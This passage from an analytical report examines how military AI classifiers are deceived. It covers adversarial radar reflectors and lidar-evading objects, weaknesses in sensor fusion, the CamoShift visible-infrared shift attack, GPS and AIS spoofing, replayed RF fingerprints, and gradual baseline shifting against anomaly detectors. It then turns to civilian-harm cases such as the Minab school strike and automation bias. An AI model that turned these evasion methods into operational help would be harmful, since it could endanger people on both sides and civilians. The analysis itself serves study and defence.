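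All of this work was done in simulation, and Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar classifier. Several of their assumptions would matter in the field. MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so the researchers had to choose how bright a reflector would be relative to a vehicle. They also simply added the reflector and vehicle images together, which leaves out echoes that bounce between a reflector and the hull, and cases where the hull hides a reflector from the radar. The attacker also has to know the classifier and the radar's specifications.

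The success rate counts any wrong label, and MSTAR's ten types are nearly all military vehicles. An army gains little if a classifier mistakes a BTR-60 troop carrier for a BTR-70. The test also doesn't cover the earlier step of finding the vehicle, since each image already has one in the middle. Extra bright points could make the vehicle easier for the radar's owner to find.

### False and missing laser points

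A laser scanner, or lidar, fires laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. A classifier learns the shapes the points form. An opponent can add false points by sending laser light back to the scanner at the right moment, or remove real ones with surfaces that deflect the beam. Most of the research concerns self-driving cars.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) tested a 3D-printed object whose shape was computed to avoid detection. When the object was placed in front of a lidar scanner mounted on a car, the scanner's software missed it in 107 of 108 frames. In a separate miniature set-up, the object evaded both scanner and camera at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. Unlike the radar attacks, this one has worked on a real sensor.

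### Combining the sensors

*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) notes that many researchers regard sensor fusion as a defence because a second sensor can confirm or contradict the first. The software can combine the data at different points. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early fusion as joining raw data or simple features before one network processes them. In late fusion, the software processes each sensor's data separately almost to the end, then combines the results. Many recent designs merge the features somewhere in between.

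With late fusion, protection against camouflage depends on the rule for combining the sensors' results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that paint cuts an ordinary camera's chance of finding a truck to 30%, while a thermal camera still finds it 90% of the time, and that the two sensors err independently. If the system reports whatever either sensor finds, it reports the truck 93% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.1). If it requires both to agree, it reports the truck 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9), which is less often than either sensor would find it alone.

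With decoys, the advantage shifts to the strict rule. If an unheated dummy fools the ordinary camera 60% of the time and the thermal camera 10%, the lenient rule accepts it 64% of the time and the strict rule only 6%. Neither rule protects well against both hiding and decoys, so an opponent who knows which rule is in use can choose whichever deception works against it.

### When one sensor dominates

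Most research systems learn from training data how much to rely on each sensor, and they can learn to rely too heavily on one. *Causal Mode Multiplexer* (2024) examined detectors that combine ordinary and thermal cameras to find pedestrians. In existing datasets, nearly every labelled person shows up clearly in the thermal image, so the detectors learn to expect a heat signature and miss people who are plainly visible to the ordinary camera but whose heat is hidden. *Strip-Fusion* (2026) gives the example of a pedestrian in a heat-insulating jacket. Someone evading such a system may need to hide only from the thermal camera.

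Zhou and colleagues tested two camera-radar object detectors and found that both relied more on the camera than on the radar. They used nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and altered the recorded data from one sensor at a time. Moderate motion blur in the camera images lowered the detectors' mean average precision by 24% and 25%. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it by about 3%, and adding half as many false points as there were real ones lowered it by 2% and 7%.

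The camera result probably understates the damage from blur, because the researchers blurred only the front camera, one of six in nuScenes. Each detector scored nearly the same under almost every kind of strong blur, which suggests that it had lost most of the front view and was relying on the other five cameras.

Radar made little difference because detectors that combine it with a camera commonly use the camera to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This defends against radar deception by discarding most false echoes. But it also leaves radar little chance to recover a vehicle that the camera has missed, even though catching such misses is the main reason for adding a second sensor.

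A second sensor can make a system easier to attack. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) reports that adding a camera to a laser scanner had this effect on a detector, mainly because the image features were fragile. *Fusion is Not Enough* shows that camera-laser systems can be attacked through the camera alone, although the laser scanner usually contributes more. These results come from cars, and a military system that weights its sensors differently may have a different weak point. But an army can't assume that a system with two sensors is as hard to fool as its better sensor alone.

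### Keeping the evidence consistent, or breaking it

When neither sensor dominates, an attacker has to deceive both consistently. A truck that disappears from the visible-light image but stays bright in the thermal one creates a mismatch that software could flag. One way to avoid this is to use materials that affect both sensors. Huang and colleagues simulated patches made from about 20 industrial materials, each with a known colour and emissivity, and used a genetic algorithm to arrange them. On drone images of vehicles, the patches defeated five detectors 64% to 82% of the time, compared with 2% to 11% for random patches. In simulated snow, desert and city scenes, the figure was 54% to 59%. They did not make a physical patch, and their simulation leaves out reflected heat.

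Physical tests on cars show that a deception can produce consistent readings across sensors. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes an object that combined smooth metal to deflect radar, a coloured patch for the camera and reflective surfaces for the laser scanner. When suitably placed, such objects hid a vehicle from all three sensors on a real test car. An attack developed by Hallyburton and colleagues in 2022 adds false laser points along the line of sight to a real object. These points remain consistent with the camera image because an ordinary camera measures distance poorly. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), the attack compromised all eight detection programs the researchers tested.

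*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes CamoShift, an attack that makes a vehicle appear in different places in ordinary and infrared images. Detectors that combine the two kinds of image rely on an object appearing in the same place in both. CamoShift first computes a patch that resembles rust, dried mud or another natural texture, and a second model estimates how the patch would look in infrared. Software then cuts the vehicle out of the infrared image, fills the hole with background and pastes the vehicle back a short distance away. The maximum shift depends on the vehicle's size in the image and is 12 pixels for the smallest vehicles. The detector then combines the visible vehicle with empty infrared background.

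The researchers tested it on four datasets. On drone images of vehicles, the mean average precision of COMO, a detector designed for such paired images, fell from 88.1 to 21.8. In 64% of cases, COMO found the vehicle at neither its real nor its shifted position. Patches computed against COMO caused the same failure in two other detectors in 78% and 87% of cases.

The shift contributed much of this. Adding it raised the camouflaged patch's success rate from 44% to 60%, and better balancing of the attack against the camouflage accounted for the rest. The researchers counted detections at the shifted position as failures of the attack. Ignoring those detections would have raised the success rate against YOLOv8 from 78% to 94%, but a weapon could still find a vehicle marked a few pixels from its true position.

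These results come from edited image files. The infrared half of the attack is the harder one to reproduce outdoors, because paint cannot move a truck's heat elsewhere. An army would have to hide the real heat and show a convincing false source beside it, which the experiment did not test. The model that predicts the patch's infrared appearance learned from paired images and does not simulate heat.

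Zhu and colleagues say the shift represents mismatches that occur when two cameras photograph a moving scene at slightly different times. For a vehicle moving across the picture at speed $v$, with a time difference $\Delta t$ and a ground width $g$ per pixel, the mismatch in pixels is

$$\frac{v\,\Delta t}{g}$$

A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 60 centimetres in the 0.04 seconds between the cameras' images. At 5 centimetres of ground per pixel, this is a shift of 12 pixels, the maximum the attack allows for the smallest vehicles. But the driver cannot control the cameras' timing, and a parked truck does not benefit from it.

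Timing errors can also do great damage in other combined systems. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes DejaVu, an attack that desynchronises a self-driving car's sensors. Delaying the laser scanner by a single frame reduced mean average precision by 88.5%. An attacker would presumably need access to the car's electronics to do this, but a badly synchronised system could produce a smaller delay on its own.

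## False position, identity and radio signals

Military systems that label objects seldom rely on cameras and radar alone. A ship on a commander's display often has a name and type only because its crew broadcast them, and a drone's software uses satellite signals to attach a location to each picture. An opponent who falsifies these signals can change an object's label or apparent location without altering its paint, heat or radar echo.

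### Why a receiver accepts a signal

A satellite navigation receiver computes its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. Jamming does this with noise, which leaves the receiver without a position, while spoofing uses counterfeit signals, so the receiver keeps working but computes a false position. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues note in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) that civilian GPS signals typically have neither encryption nor authentication, so the receiver can't check who sent them. Military GPS signals are encrypted and much harder to counterfeit, but cheap drones often carry civilian receivers.

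Large ships and all passenger ships must broadcast their identity, position, speed and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A moving ship sends a report every 2 to 10 seconds. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) points out that the identity is just a number the sender writes into the message. Any AIS transmitter can use any ship's number, and receivers accept any message in the right format. Aircraft broadcast similar reports through ADS-B, which also lacks authentication.

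Friend-or-foe systems are better protected. One side sends a coded question, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends a coded reply. Modern military versions encrypt the exchange, so an enemy without the key cannot work out the reply, and a recording of an old reply is useless once the question changes. Older and civilian transponder modes do not authenticate their replies. Even a perfect system can confirm only friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, so software that treats every silent aircraft as hostile will misclassify some civilian and friendly ones.

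Armies also identify radars and radios by the signals they emit. A receiver compares features such as frequency and pulse timing with a library of known equipment. These signals contain no proof of identity that the receiver can check, so a good enough imitation gets the same label as the original.

### A tanker that reports itself as a trawler

Nielsen (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks*, built a classifier that sorts moving ships into cargo ships, tankers, passenger ships, high-speed craft and fishing vessels. Nielsen divided eight days of AIS reports from the Baltic Sea around Bornholm into 1,910 trips and computed 31 features for each, covering speed, course, route and the ship's dimensions. Because these features come from AIS reports, false reports could change a ship's label. The best model labelled about 92% of 382 held-out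 trips correctly, and most of its errors were mix-ups between cargo ships and tankers.

The most influential feature was the position of the bridge, estimated from the position of the ship's antenna:

$$\text{bridge ratio} = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

$A$ is the distance from the bow to the antenna and $B$ the distance from the antenna to the stern. A tanker with its bridge near the stern might have $A = 200$ metres and $B = 40$ metres, so the ratio $A/(A+B)$ is 0.83. But the model takes both numbers from the ship's own report. If the crew enters the dimensions of a trawler, such as 12 and 18, the ratio falls to 0.40 and the length to 30 metres, and every other feature based on length changes too. The model also uses maximum speed, so the crew has to report speeds that a trawler could reach, along a route that a trawler might take. If enough features match a fishing vessel, the model labels the tanker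 "fishing", even though the ship looks the same.

Nielsen did not test falsified reports, so the number of false entries needed to change a label is unknown. The training labels can also be false because ships reported their own types. If a crew always lies about its ship's type, the model is trained on a wrong example.

The model also cannot label a ship as military, because the data contained only 28 trips by military vessels and Nielsen left them out of the training. He then used the model to fill in missing ship types, so a warship that left its type blank would get a civilian label without any deception.

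A radar or satellite image could expose the false trawler, since a 240-metre hull does not look like a 30-metre one, but only if a person or software compares the image with the AIS data. A system that copies the AIS name onto the nearest radar contact will hide the mismatch. Receivers that detect a ship's other radio emissions provide another check, and *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) analyses a statistical method for combining AIS data with data on those emissions.

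The reports can also contradict each other. A ship moving at 12 knots covers 3.7 kilometres in ten minutes, so if it reports positions 8 kilometres apart within that time, at least one is wrong. Nielsen deleted impossible speeds and positions before training, which is sensible when building a ship classifier. A surveillance system should keep them, because they may be the best evidence of spoofing.

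### The right label in the wrong place

False satellite navigation usually leaves a camera image intact. Suppose a drone films a truck and its detector correctly labels it. To put the truck on a map, the software adds the truck's offset from the drone, $r$, to the drone's own estimated position, $\hat{p}$:

$$\hat{t} = \hat{p} + r$$

If spoofing moves $\hat{p}$ two kilometres east, the truck's estimated position $\hat{t}$ also moves two kilometres east. A more robust detector would not help, because the detector made no mistake.

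A position error becomes dangerous when software uses the position to look something up. Armies keep no-strike lists with the coordinates of hospitals, schools and other protected places. If a drone films vehicles in a hospital courtyard, the software should find the hospital on the list and warn the operator. If the position is off by two kilometres, the software may check an empty field instead and give no warning. An error could also place a missile launcher at a hospital's coordinates and stop a lawful strike. An autonomous drone restricted to an area defined by coordinates could leave that area while its receiver still placed it inside.

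These dangers follow from how such systems calculate positions. None of the spoofing reports below describes a strike that went wrong this way.

A classifier of ship tracks uses positions as input, so one false signal can both make a ship appear in the wrong place and change its label.

### Ships at airports and a tanker that may not exist

Raymaker and colleagues looked for spoofing in AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their software predicted each ship's next position from its recent movement. It flagged positions more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, speeds above 60 knots and ships on land. It then searched for places where many ships showed such errors at once, since a fault or false report from one ship would not affect its neighbours.

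They found 31 hotspots and report strong evidence of spoofing in 22. Outside reports of spoofing match 13 of these, and the only evidence for the other nine is the pattern of the false tracks. As a check, they ran the software on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, and it flagged at most 1% of ships in each. The method misses small displacements and short episodes, so the true extent of spoofing is probably larger.

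In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in circles. Near Gaza, dozens of ships seemed to jump to the same spot at an airport in Jordan. In the Red Sea, the false tracks ran in straight lines, and the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground there in May 2025 after its reported position shifted onto one of them. Raymaker and colleagues found false tracks from January 2025 at the same latitude to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre. This is good evidence that the same source was operating months before the accident.

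Interference in the Persian Gulf grew sharply after the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. The counts below come from *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026), *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) and *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (The National, 2026).

| Period in 2026 | Scale | Who supplied the figure | Reported by |
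|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | More than 1,100 ships | Windward, a shipping intelligence firm | Hunt |
| 28 February to 3 March | 1,735 events affecting 655 ships | Lloyd's List Intelligence | Hunt |
| 24 hours to 10 March | More than 600 events | Joint Maritime Information Center | Schuler |
| June | 970 ships a day | A witness to a UK parliamentary hearing | The National |

These figures do not form a trend. Windward counted more ships in one day than Lloyd's List Intelligence did in about four, so the two firms must have used different definitions or data. The June figure is for jamming, and the others do not separate jamming from spoofing. Iran may not have caused all of the interference. Analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* think the United Arab Emirates and Qatar may have contributed, since it also hampers satellite-guided weapons.

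One incident was clearly spoofing. On 10 March, ships near the Emirati coast appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. The ship-tracking service MarineTraffic found that the tracks did not match the ships' reported headings. Ships normally take their heading from a compass, so the heading can stay correct while the satellite position is false.

Some crews falsify their own positions. The *Hyperion*, a tanker under sanctions for carrying Russian oil, reported false positions on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal positions. Raymaker and colleagues estimate that between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels did something similar. Switching AIS off would alarm insurers and ports, whereas a ship sending a false track continues to report. People in the port can see the ship, so the false reports are meant for distant observers who rely on the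 data.

gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) describes an apparently invented ship. In November 2026, tracking signals for the *Khat Shekan*, supposedly an Iranian supertanker, showed it passing a US naval blockade. It had no International Maritime Organization number, which a real ship keeps throughout its working life, and no record of earlier voyages. Several other tracking services did not show it. MarineTraffic concluded that the signals were spoofed, and analysts said the ship might not exist. Records were enough to raise suspicion without a satellite image.

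In these accounts, the false signals affected crews, tracking services and analysts. None describes an AI classifier that gave a wrong label because of them. Some models probably received the signals, since Nielsen notes that MarineTraffic sells access to vessel types "detected" by AI.

### Imitating a headquarters or a radar

A headquarters can reveal itself through its radio traffic, even if the enemy cannot decrypt the messages. A classifier can learn to recognize the pattern of many transmitters close together, frequent messages and regular replies from other units. A false headquarters has to reproduce this pattern, including its daily rhythm, while the real one keeps quiet. If both transmit, the enemy finds two headquarters and may attack both. A false radar has to match the frequency and timing that the enemy's signal library lists for the real one.

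This equipment is on the market. Defense One reports that the Chinese company Chengdu M&S Electronics sells devices that generate false targets and simulators that play back hostile radar and radio signals, and that Balu Electronics sells simulators that create crowded radio environments. The article gives no figures on how well the equipment works against a classifier. As with other decoys, a second sensor can expose the deception, for instance when a thermal image shows an empty wood where the headquarters should be.

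### Recognising the transmitter

Two radios of the same model never transmit exactly alike. Small manufacturing differences shift the frequency or distort the signal slightly, and a neural network can learn to recognise these radio fingerprints. Abdul Razak and colleagues tested this as a defence against false AIS identities. They trained a network on signals from 35 ships passing through the Bosphorus and tested it on signals recorded at least ten days later, including some from 31 ships absent from the training data.

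A single message contains too little evidence, so the system adds up evidence from all the messages that claim the same identity:

$$g_t = \max\left(0,\; g_{t-1} + \ln\frac{0.095}{p_t}\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of genuine messages that look less like the known fingerprints than message $t$ does. A typical message, with $p_t = 0.5$, lowers the running total $g_t$ by 1.66, while an odd one, with $p_t = 0.01$, raises it by 2.25. The system sounds an alarm when the total reaches about 37, so 17 of these odd messages in a row would trigger it. A moving ship sends that many in half a minute to three minutes.

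The system detected 88.8% of the unknown transmitters and raised false alarms for 5.3% of the known ones. Achieving this required resetting the threshold with fresh, genuine traffic, because the original threshold would have produced a false alarm rate of 20.9%. Even at the lower rate, 200 honest ships and one impostor would produce about 11 false alarms and probably one true one, so an alarm is a reason to look at the ship but weak evidence of deception.

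When a known ship used another known ship's identity, checking only whether the transmitter was familiar did no better than chance at detecting the deception. Comparing the signal with the claimed ship's fingerprint exposed nearly all such impostors. The evidence comes from one receiver in one place over 13 days, and the team did not test an attacker who copies a fingerprint.

Other research suggests that copying may be easier than it sounds. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise four laboratory transmitters. When an attacker recorded their signals and replayed them from a fifth radio, the network accepted the replays as legitimate about 96% of the time. The network had no "unknown" label, and rejecting low-confidence answers did not protect it enough.

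After a change of time and place, the network also labelled one legitimate transmitter as another 98.7% of the time, although its training accuracy was 99.95%. The researchers conclude that it had confused the transmitters' hardware with their surroundings and signal patterns, much as the radar classifiers described earlier learned features of the ground around a vehicle.

An attacker can also compute a disturbance that makes a neural network misidentify radios. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, against a network that identified ten low-power radios. They trained a substitute network on signals from other devices and used it to compute one disturbance for all messages. The target network then misidentified 81.7% of messages, although the attacker knew almost nothing about it.

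That figure covers any misidentification, which would help a transmitter avoid recognition but not impersonate a chosen device. With full knowledge of the network, the team could make up to 98.9% of messages appear to come from a chosen device. They added the disturbance digitally to the network's input, which they describe as the worst case. A real attacker would have to transmit it through the air, where distance, reflections and timing would alter it.

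### Authentication and other ways to find a position

Cryptographic authentication would stop most impersonation, because a sender without the right key could not produce a valid message. Europe's Galileo satellites already broadcast data that lets suitable receivers check whether a civilian navigation message is genuine. But an attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late, so that the messages still pass the check but their arrival times give a false position. Authentication also proves only who sent a message, not that it is true, so the crew of the *Hyperion* could have sent false positions under a valid signature.

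Checking whether a signal is truthful requires an independent source. In March 2026, the European Union's maritime security centre for the region advised ships in the Gulf to rely more on radar and visual navigation, according to Schuler. A ship's radar measures the distance to the coast directly, so a false satellite position shows up as a coastline in the wrong place. However, the mismatch does not show what caused it. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* warns that complex military AI could make foreign interference hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure.

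Inertial navigation needs no outside signal once it has a starting position. Sensors measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation, and software adds up the movements. The small errors add up too. Over short periods, a constant acceleration error $b$ produces a position error of

$$\frac{1}{2}bt^2$$

With $b = 0.001$ metres per second squared, the error is 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. This is accurate enough to reject a satellite position that suddenly jumps two kilometres, but less useful against a false position that drifts slowly, because the software may treat the difference as inertial error.

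Visual navigation can correct the drift by matching the camera's view to stored images of the ground. It works best over distinctive terrain and poorly over open sea, in fog or where shelling has changed the landscape. Like any image-matching software, it can also make mistakes.

People can also navigate without satellites, but more slowly. The National reports that Britain's maritime agency has urged ships to be able to operate without GPS, and that crews are refreshing their skills with charts and maps. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the parliamentary hearing that soldiers also train with map and compass. He said fighting that way would not be efficient, because 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space.

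Software can also allow for an uncertain position. If its navigation sources give positions 500 metres apart, it can search the no-strike list for everything within at least 500 metres of the target instead of checking a single point. This would produce more warnings, some needless, but the software would be less likely to miss a hospital because of a false position.

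## Imitating civilian traffic, and the cost of misclassification

An army that can't hide a truck from every camera, radar and receiver can instead make it look like the civilian traffic around it. Unlike striped paint, a civilian disguise makes the truck resemble images that the model classifies well, so the model is likely to label it "civilian truck" with a high score. A system that sends only uncertain labels to a person for checking would not send this one, and the disguise might fool a person who did check it.

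### Looking and moving like a civilian

Crews can disguise a military vehicle, for instance by covering a rocket launcher so that it looks like an ordinary lorry. They can also load ammunition into a real civilian lorry, which needs no disguise. In that case the classifier labels the lorry correctly, but it is wrong to conclude that the lorry is harmless. More training images would not help, because the cargo isn't visible in the picture.

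Location can mislead in a similar way. People are less likely to suspect a lorry at a food market than one in a forest clearing, and classifiers that rely on the background are less likely to flag it.

Behaviour is harder to imitate, because moving like civilian traffic slows military units down. Military convoys often keep even gaps and travel at hours when few civilians are on the road. To blend in, the crews have to split up and drive when civilians do. If 20 trucks leave 15 minutes apart, the last one sets off 4 hours and 45 minutes after the first. A patrol boat posing as a trawler has to move slowly back and forth over fishing grounds, so it makes little progress towards a destination.

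### Matching or shifting what counts as normal

Some surveillance software does not look for particular targets. It learns what traffic usually does and flags whatever departs from it, as Raymaker's software did with ships that jumped away from their predicted positions. In a common design, the model estimates the probability $p(x)$ of each track $x$, which may include the route, speed, time of day and stops. It then computes a score:

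$$a(x) = -\ln p(x)$$

A track with a probability of 1 in 10 scores 2.3, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores 9.2. The software flags tracks that score above a chosen limit. An opponent can keep its scores below the limit by using common routes at common hours. If the software scores each vehicle separately, it can miss that 20 ordinary-looking trucks all went to the same warehouse.

An opponent can also shift the baseline gradually if the software keeps learning. Suppose it counts the lorries on a road each night, $x_t$, and updates a running average:

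$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t$$

A detector counts the lorries on a road each night and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the running average by more than half. The road normally carries 10 lorries a night, so the limit is 15. An army sends four extra lorries every night, and the total of 14 causes no alarm. After two weeks the average has risen to 13.1 and the limit to 19.6, so the army can send nine extra lorries in one night, 19 in total, without causing an alarm.

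The same trick can work on people. In 1973, Egypt repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal for exercises. Israel mobilised in May, at considerable expense, and no attack came. In October, Israeli military intelligence mistook the real preparations for another exercise.

A fixed baseline would prevent this gradual shift, but it would produce false alarms whenever civilian habits changed, as they constantly do in war. Families flee at odd hours with loaded cars, drivers avoid damaged bridges, and fishing crews stay in port or sail at unusual times. A model trained on peacetime traffic may therefore flag these civilians but fail to flag a military driver who keeps to a peacetime routine.

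### Disguise and ordinary use

Armies were disguising themselves as civilians long before machine learning. During the Second World War, Norwegian crews used fishing boats to carry agents and weapons from Shetland to occupied Norway, with machine guns hidden in oil drums. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service took attack drones deep into Russia in wooden cabins on ordinary lorries, then launched them at air bases. These disguises had to get past patrols, police and neighbours, so they do not show how well a disguise works against a classifier.

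Many civilian vehicles in a war zone carry soldiers without any attempt at disguise. The Russian teams that shoot at drones from pickup trucks use vehicles that are cheap, available and good on bad roads. The crew that covered a van in mirrored panels was clearly not trying to pass unnoticed. Intent matters in law, where some disguises amount to perfidy, but a camera can't detect it. Whether or not a disguise is intended, developers who want the model to find these vehicles have to train it on pickups and vans labelled as military.

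Armies also place units among civilians. Before the war with Iran, US commanders moved an operations centre from an army base in Kuwait to Port Shuaiba, a commercial port, as they spread out forces that Iran might attack. According to an army report described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), planners judged that the commercial site would deter an Iranian strike. On 1 March 2026, a drone hit the operations centre and killed six soldiers. The move put the centre in a civilian location but did not disguise it, and the published account does not explain how Iran chose its target.

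### Who pays for a lower threshold

When imitation succeeds, the other side must either miss more military vehicles or flag more civilians. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day and 20 of them are military. These figures, and the detection and false-alarm rates below, are invented.

| | Military vehicles found | Civilian vehicles flagged | Military share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
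| No imitation | 18 of 20 (90%) | about 20 of 980 (2%) | 48% |
| Imitation, same threshold | 10 of 20 (50%) | about 20 of 980 (2%) | 34% |
| Imitation, lower threshold | 18 of 20 (90%) | 98 of 980 (10%) | 16% |

If the commander leaves the threshold unchanged, eight more military vehicles go unflagged, which benefits the imitating army. Lowering the threshold catches those eight but flags about 78 more civilians, nearly ten for each military vehicle. Civilians bear most of the risk of lowering it, and the size of that risk depends on whether a flag leads to a second look or to a strike.

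The last column follows from a general formula. If $\pi$ is the share of traffic that is military, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the military share of the flagged vehicles is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

When the imitation is perfect, the classifier cannot separate the two groups, so $d$ equals $f$ at every threshold and the formula reduces to $\pi$. Only 2% of flagged vehicles are then military, the same as in a random sample. Finding 18 of the 20 military vehicles would mean also flagging about 882 civilian ones.

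The formula also shows why a good record in one place may not carry over to another. On a road near the front where half of 1,000 vehicles are military, a model with 90% detection and 2% false alarms flags 450 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so 98% of its flags are right. On the quiet road in the table, with the same error rates, about half of its flags are wrong. Operators who had good reason to trust the model at the front would no longer have it if the army moved the model to the quiet road.

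With a daily false-alarm rate of 2%, an aid truck that has to use the road every day would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag in ten days ($1 - 0.98^{10}$) if each day's result were independent. The results are unlikely to be independent, because the truck looks much the same each day. Most trucks would probably never trigger a flag, and a few that happen to resemble military ones would trigger it repeatedly.

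### Kabul, Lebanon and Gaza

Real misidentifications show what a false positive can lead to, although the most famous cases are not known to have involved deception aimed at a classifier. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Americans were looking for a car bomber in a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. They watched the aid worker load containers of water into his white Corolla and mistook them for explosives.

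Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* describes a similar strike in Lebanon in November 2023. An Israeli missile killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters, whose family had stopped to load water jugs while fleeing the fighting. According to the article, there is a real possibility that software matched both scenes to a pattern learned from earlier car bombings, but outsiders can't know how the targets were selected.

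US military investigators blamed the Kabul strike on confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Just Security calls this a common problem with AI, but it is at least as common in people, so the finding is not evidence that software selected the car as a target.

In April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars of a World Central Kitchen aid convoy in Gaza one after another, killing seven aid workers. The charity had given the army its route, and the cars had its logo on their roofs. The army's inquiry found that officers had wrongly believed the cars carried Hamas gunmen, and that the strikes broke the army's own rules. The army dismissed two officers. It also said that the drone operators could not see the logos in the dark. That is plausible if they were using thermal cameras, which barely show painted designs. A marking meant for human eyes can therefore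 fail against the sensor in use. The published findings describe human errors and do not establish that AI played any part.

### A school with a military label

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation anonymously described its findings in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

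The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the compound, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The school kept its military label because nobody corrected the record, an error that required no disguise.

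The site then went into Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, along with other possible targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Planners used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken hours in earlier wars. The officials said some staff at US Central Command relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

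The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one and did not review the school site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reports that an earlier internal finding attributed the misidentification to human error rather than to the technology. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school. Both accounts are compatible with what the officials said. The wrong label existed before Maven processed it, and Maven's role was to move it quickly onto a target list. The published accounts do not say that a model classified an image of the school as a barracks.

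Image recognition might have prevented the strike if someone had used it to compare the database entry with recent pictures. After the attack, according to a person familiar with the work, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. The tools have caught some anomalies.

Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that by early March an initial inquiry had found US forces likely responsible for the school strike, and that senators demanded the findings in July. The full inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the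 US committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

### Trusting the machine's label

The staff who expected Maven to catch old data showed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than oneself or other experts. Targeting software encourages this bias by combining many sources on a single screen, so the user sees a tidy entry for a site without seeing that the information behind it is years old. The software also shows only selected information, which makes the user less likely to think of some questions.

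*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) argues that people in such systems increasingly approve outputs without examining the intelligence themselves. It considers the delays that software removes useful, because they give people time to doubt and check. It also cites a former US intelligence analyst who said that colleagues had repeatedly warned superiors about the state of the target database. The database's rules required a fresh review of each developed target every three to five years, but many records had gone much longer without one. If he is right, a slower process would still have started from bad data, but it would have given people more chances to notice.

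Time limits how much checking is possible. Völkerrechtsblog reports nearly 2,000 US targets in the first four days of the war, while Woodcock and Dorsey report about 5,000 and an ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, checking each target for ten minutes would require 167 people working without a break.

On the invented road, the software flags 116 vehicles with the lower threshold. Checking them would take a single operator almost six hours at three minutes each, the time one decision took in the African Lion exercise. An operator who recognises 90% of the wrong flags leaves about 10 civilian vehicles marked as military, while one who hurries and recognises only half leaves 49.

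The philosopher David Danks argues in IEEE Spectrum that people are good at catching computed attacks, since nobody would mistake a turtle for a rifle. But he adds that this works only if someone looks at the original image. Surveillance produces far more data than people can examine, so software often filters it first, and some sensors may discard the image and pass on only the result. Human review is also less effective against civilian imitation than against a computed pattern, because a good civilian disguise deceives people too.

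### Strikes on friendly forces

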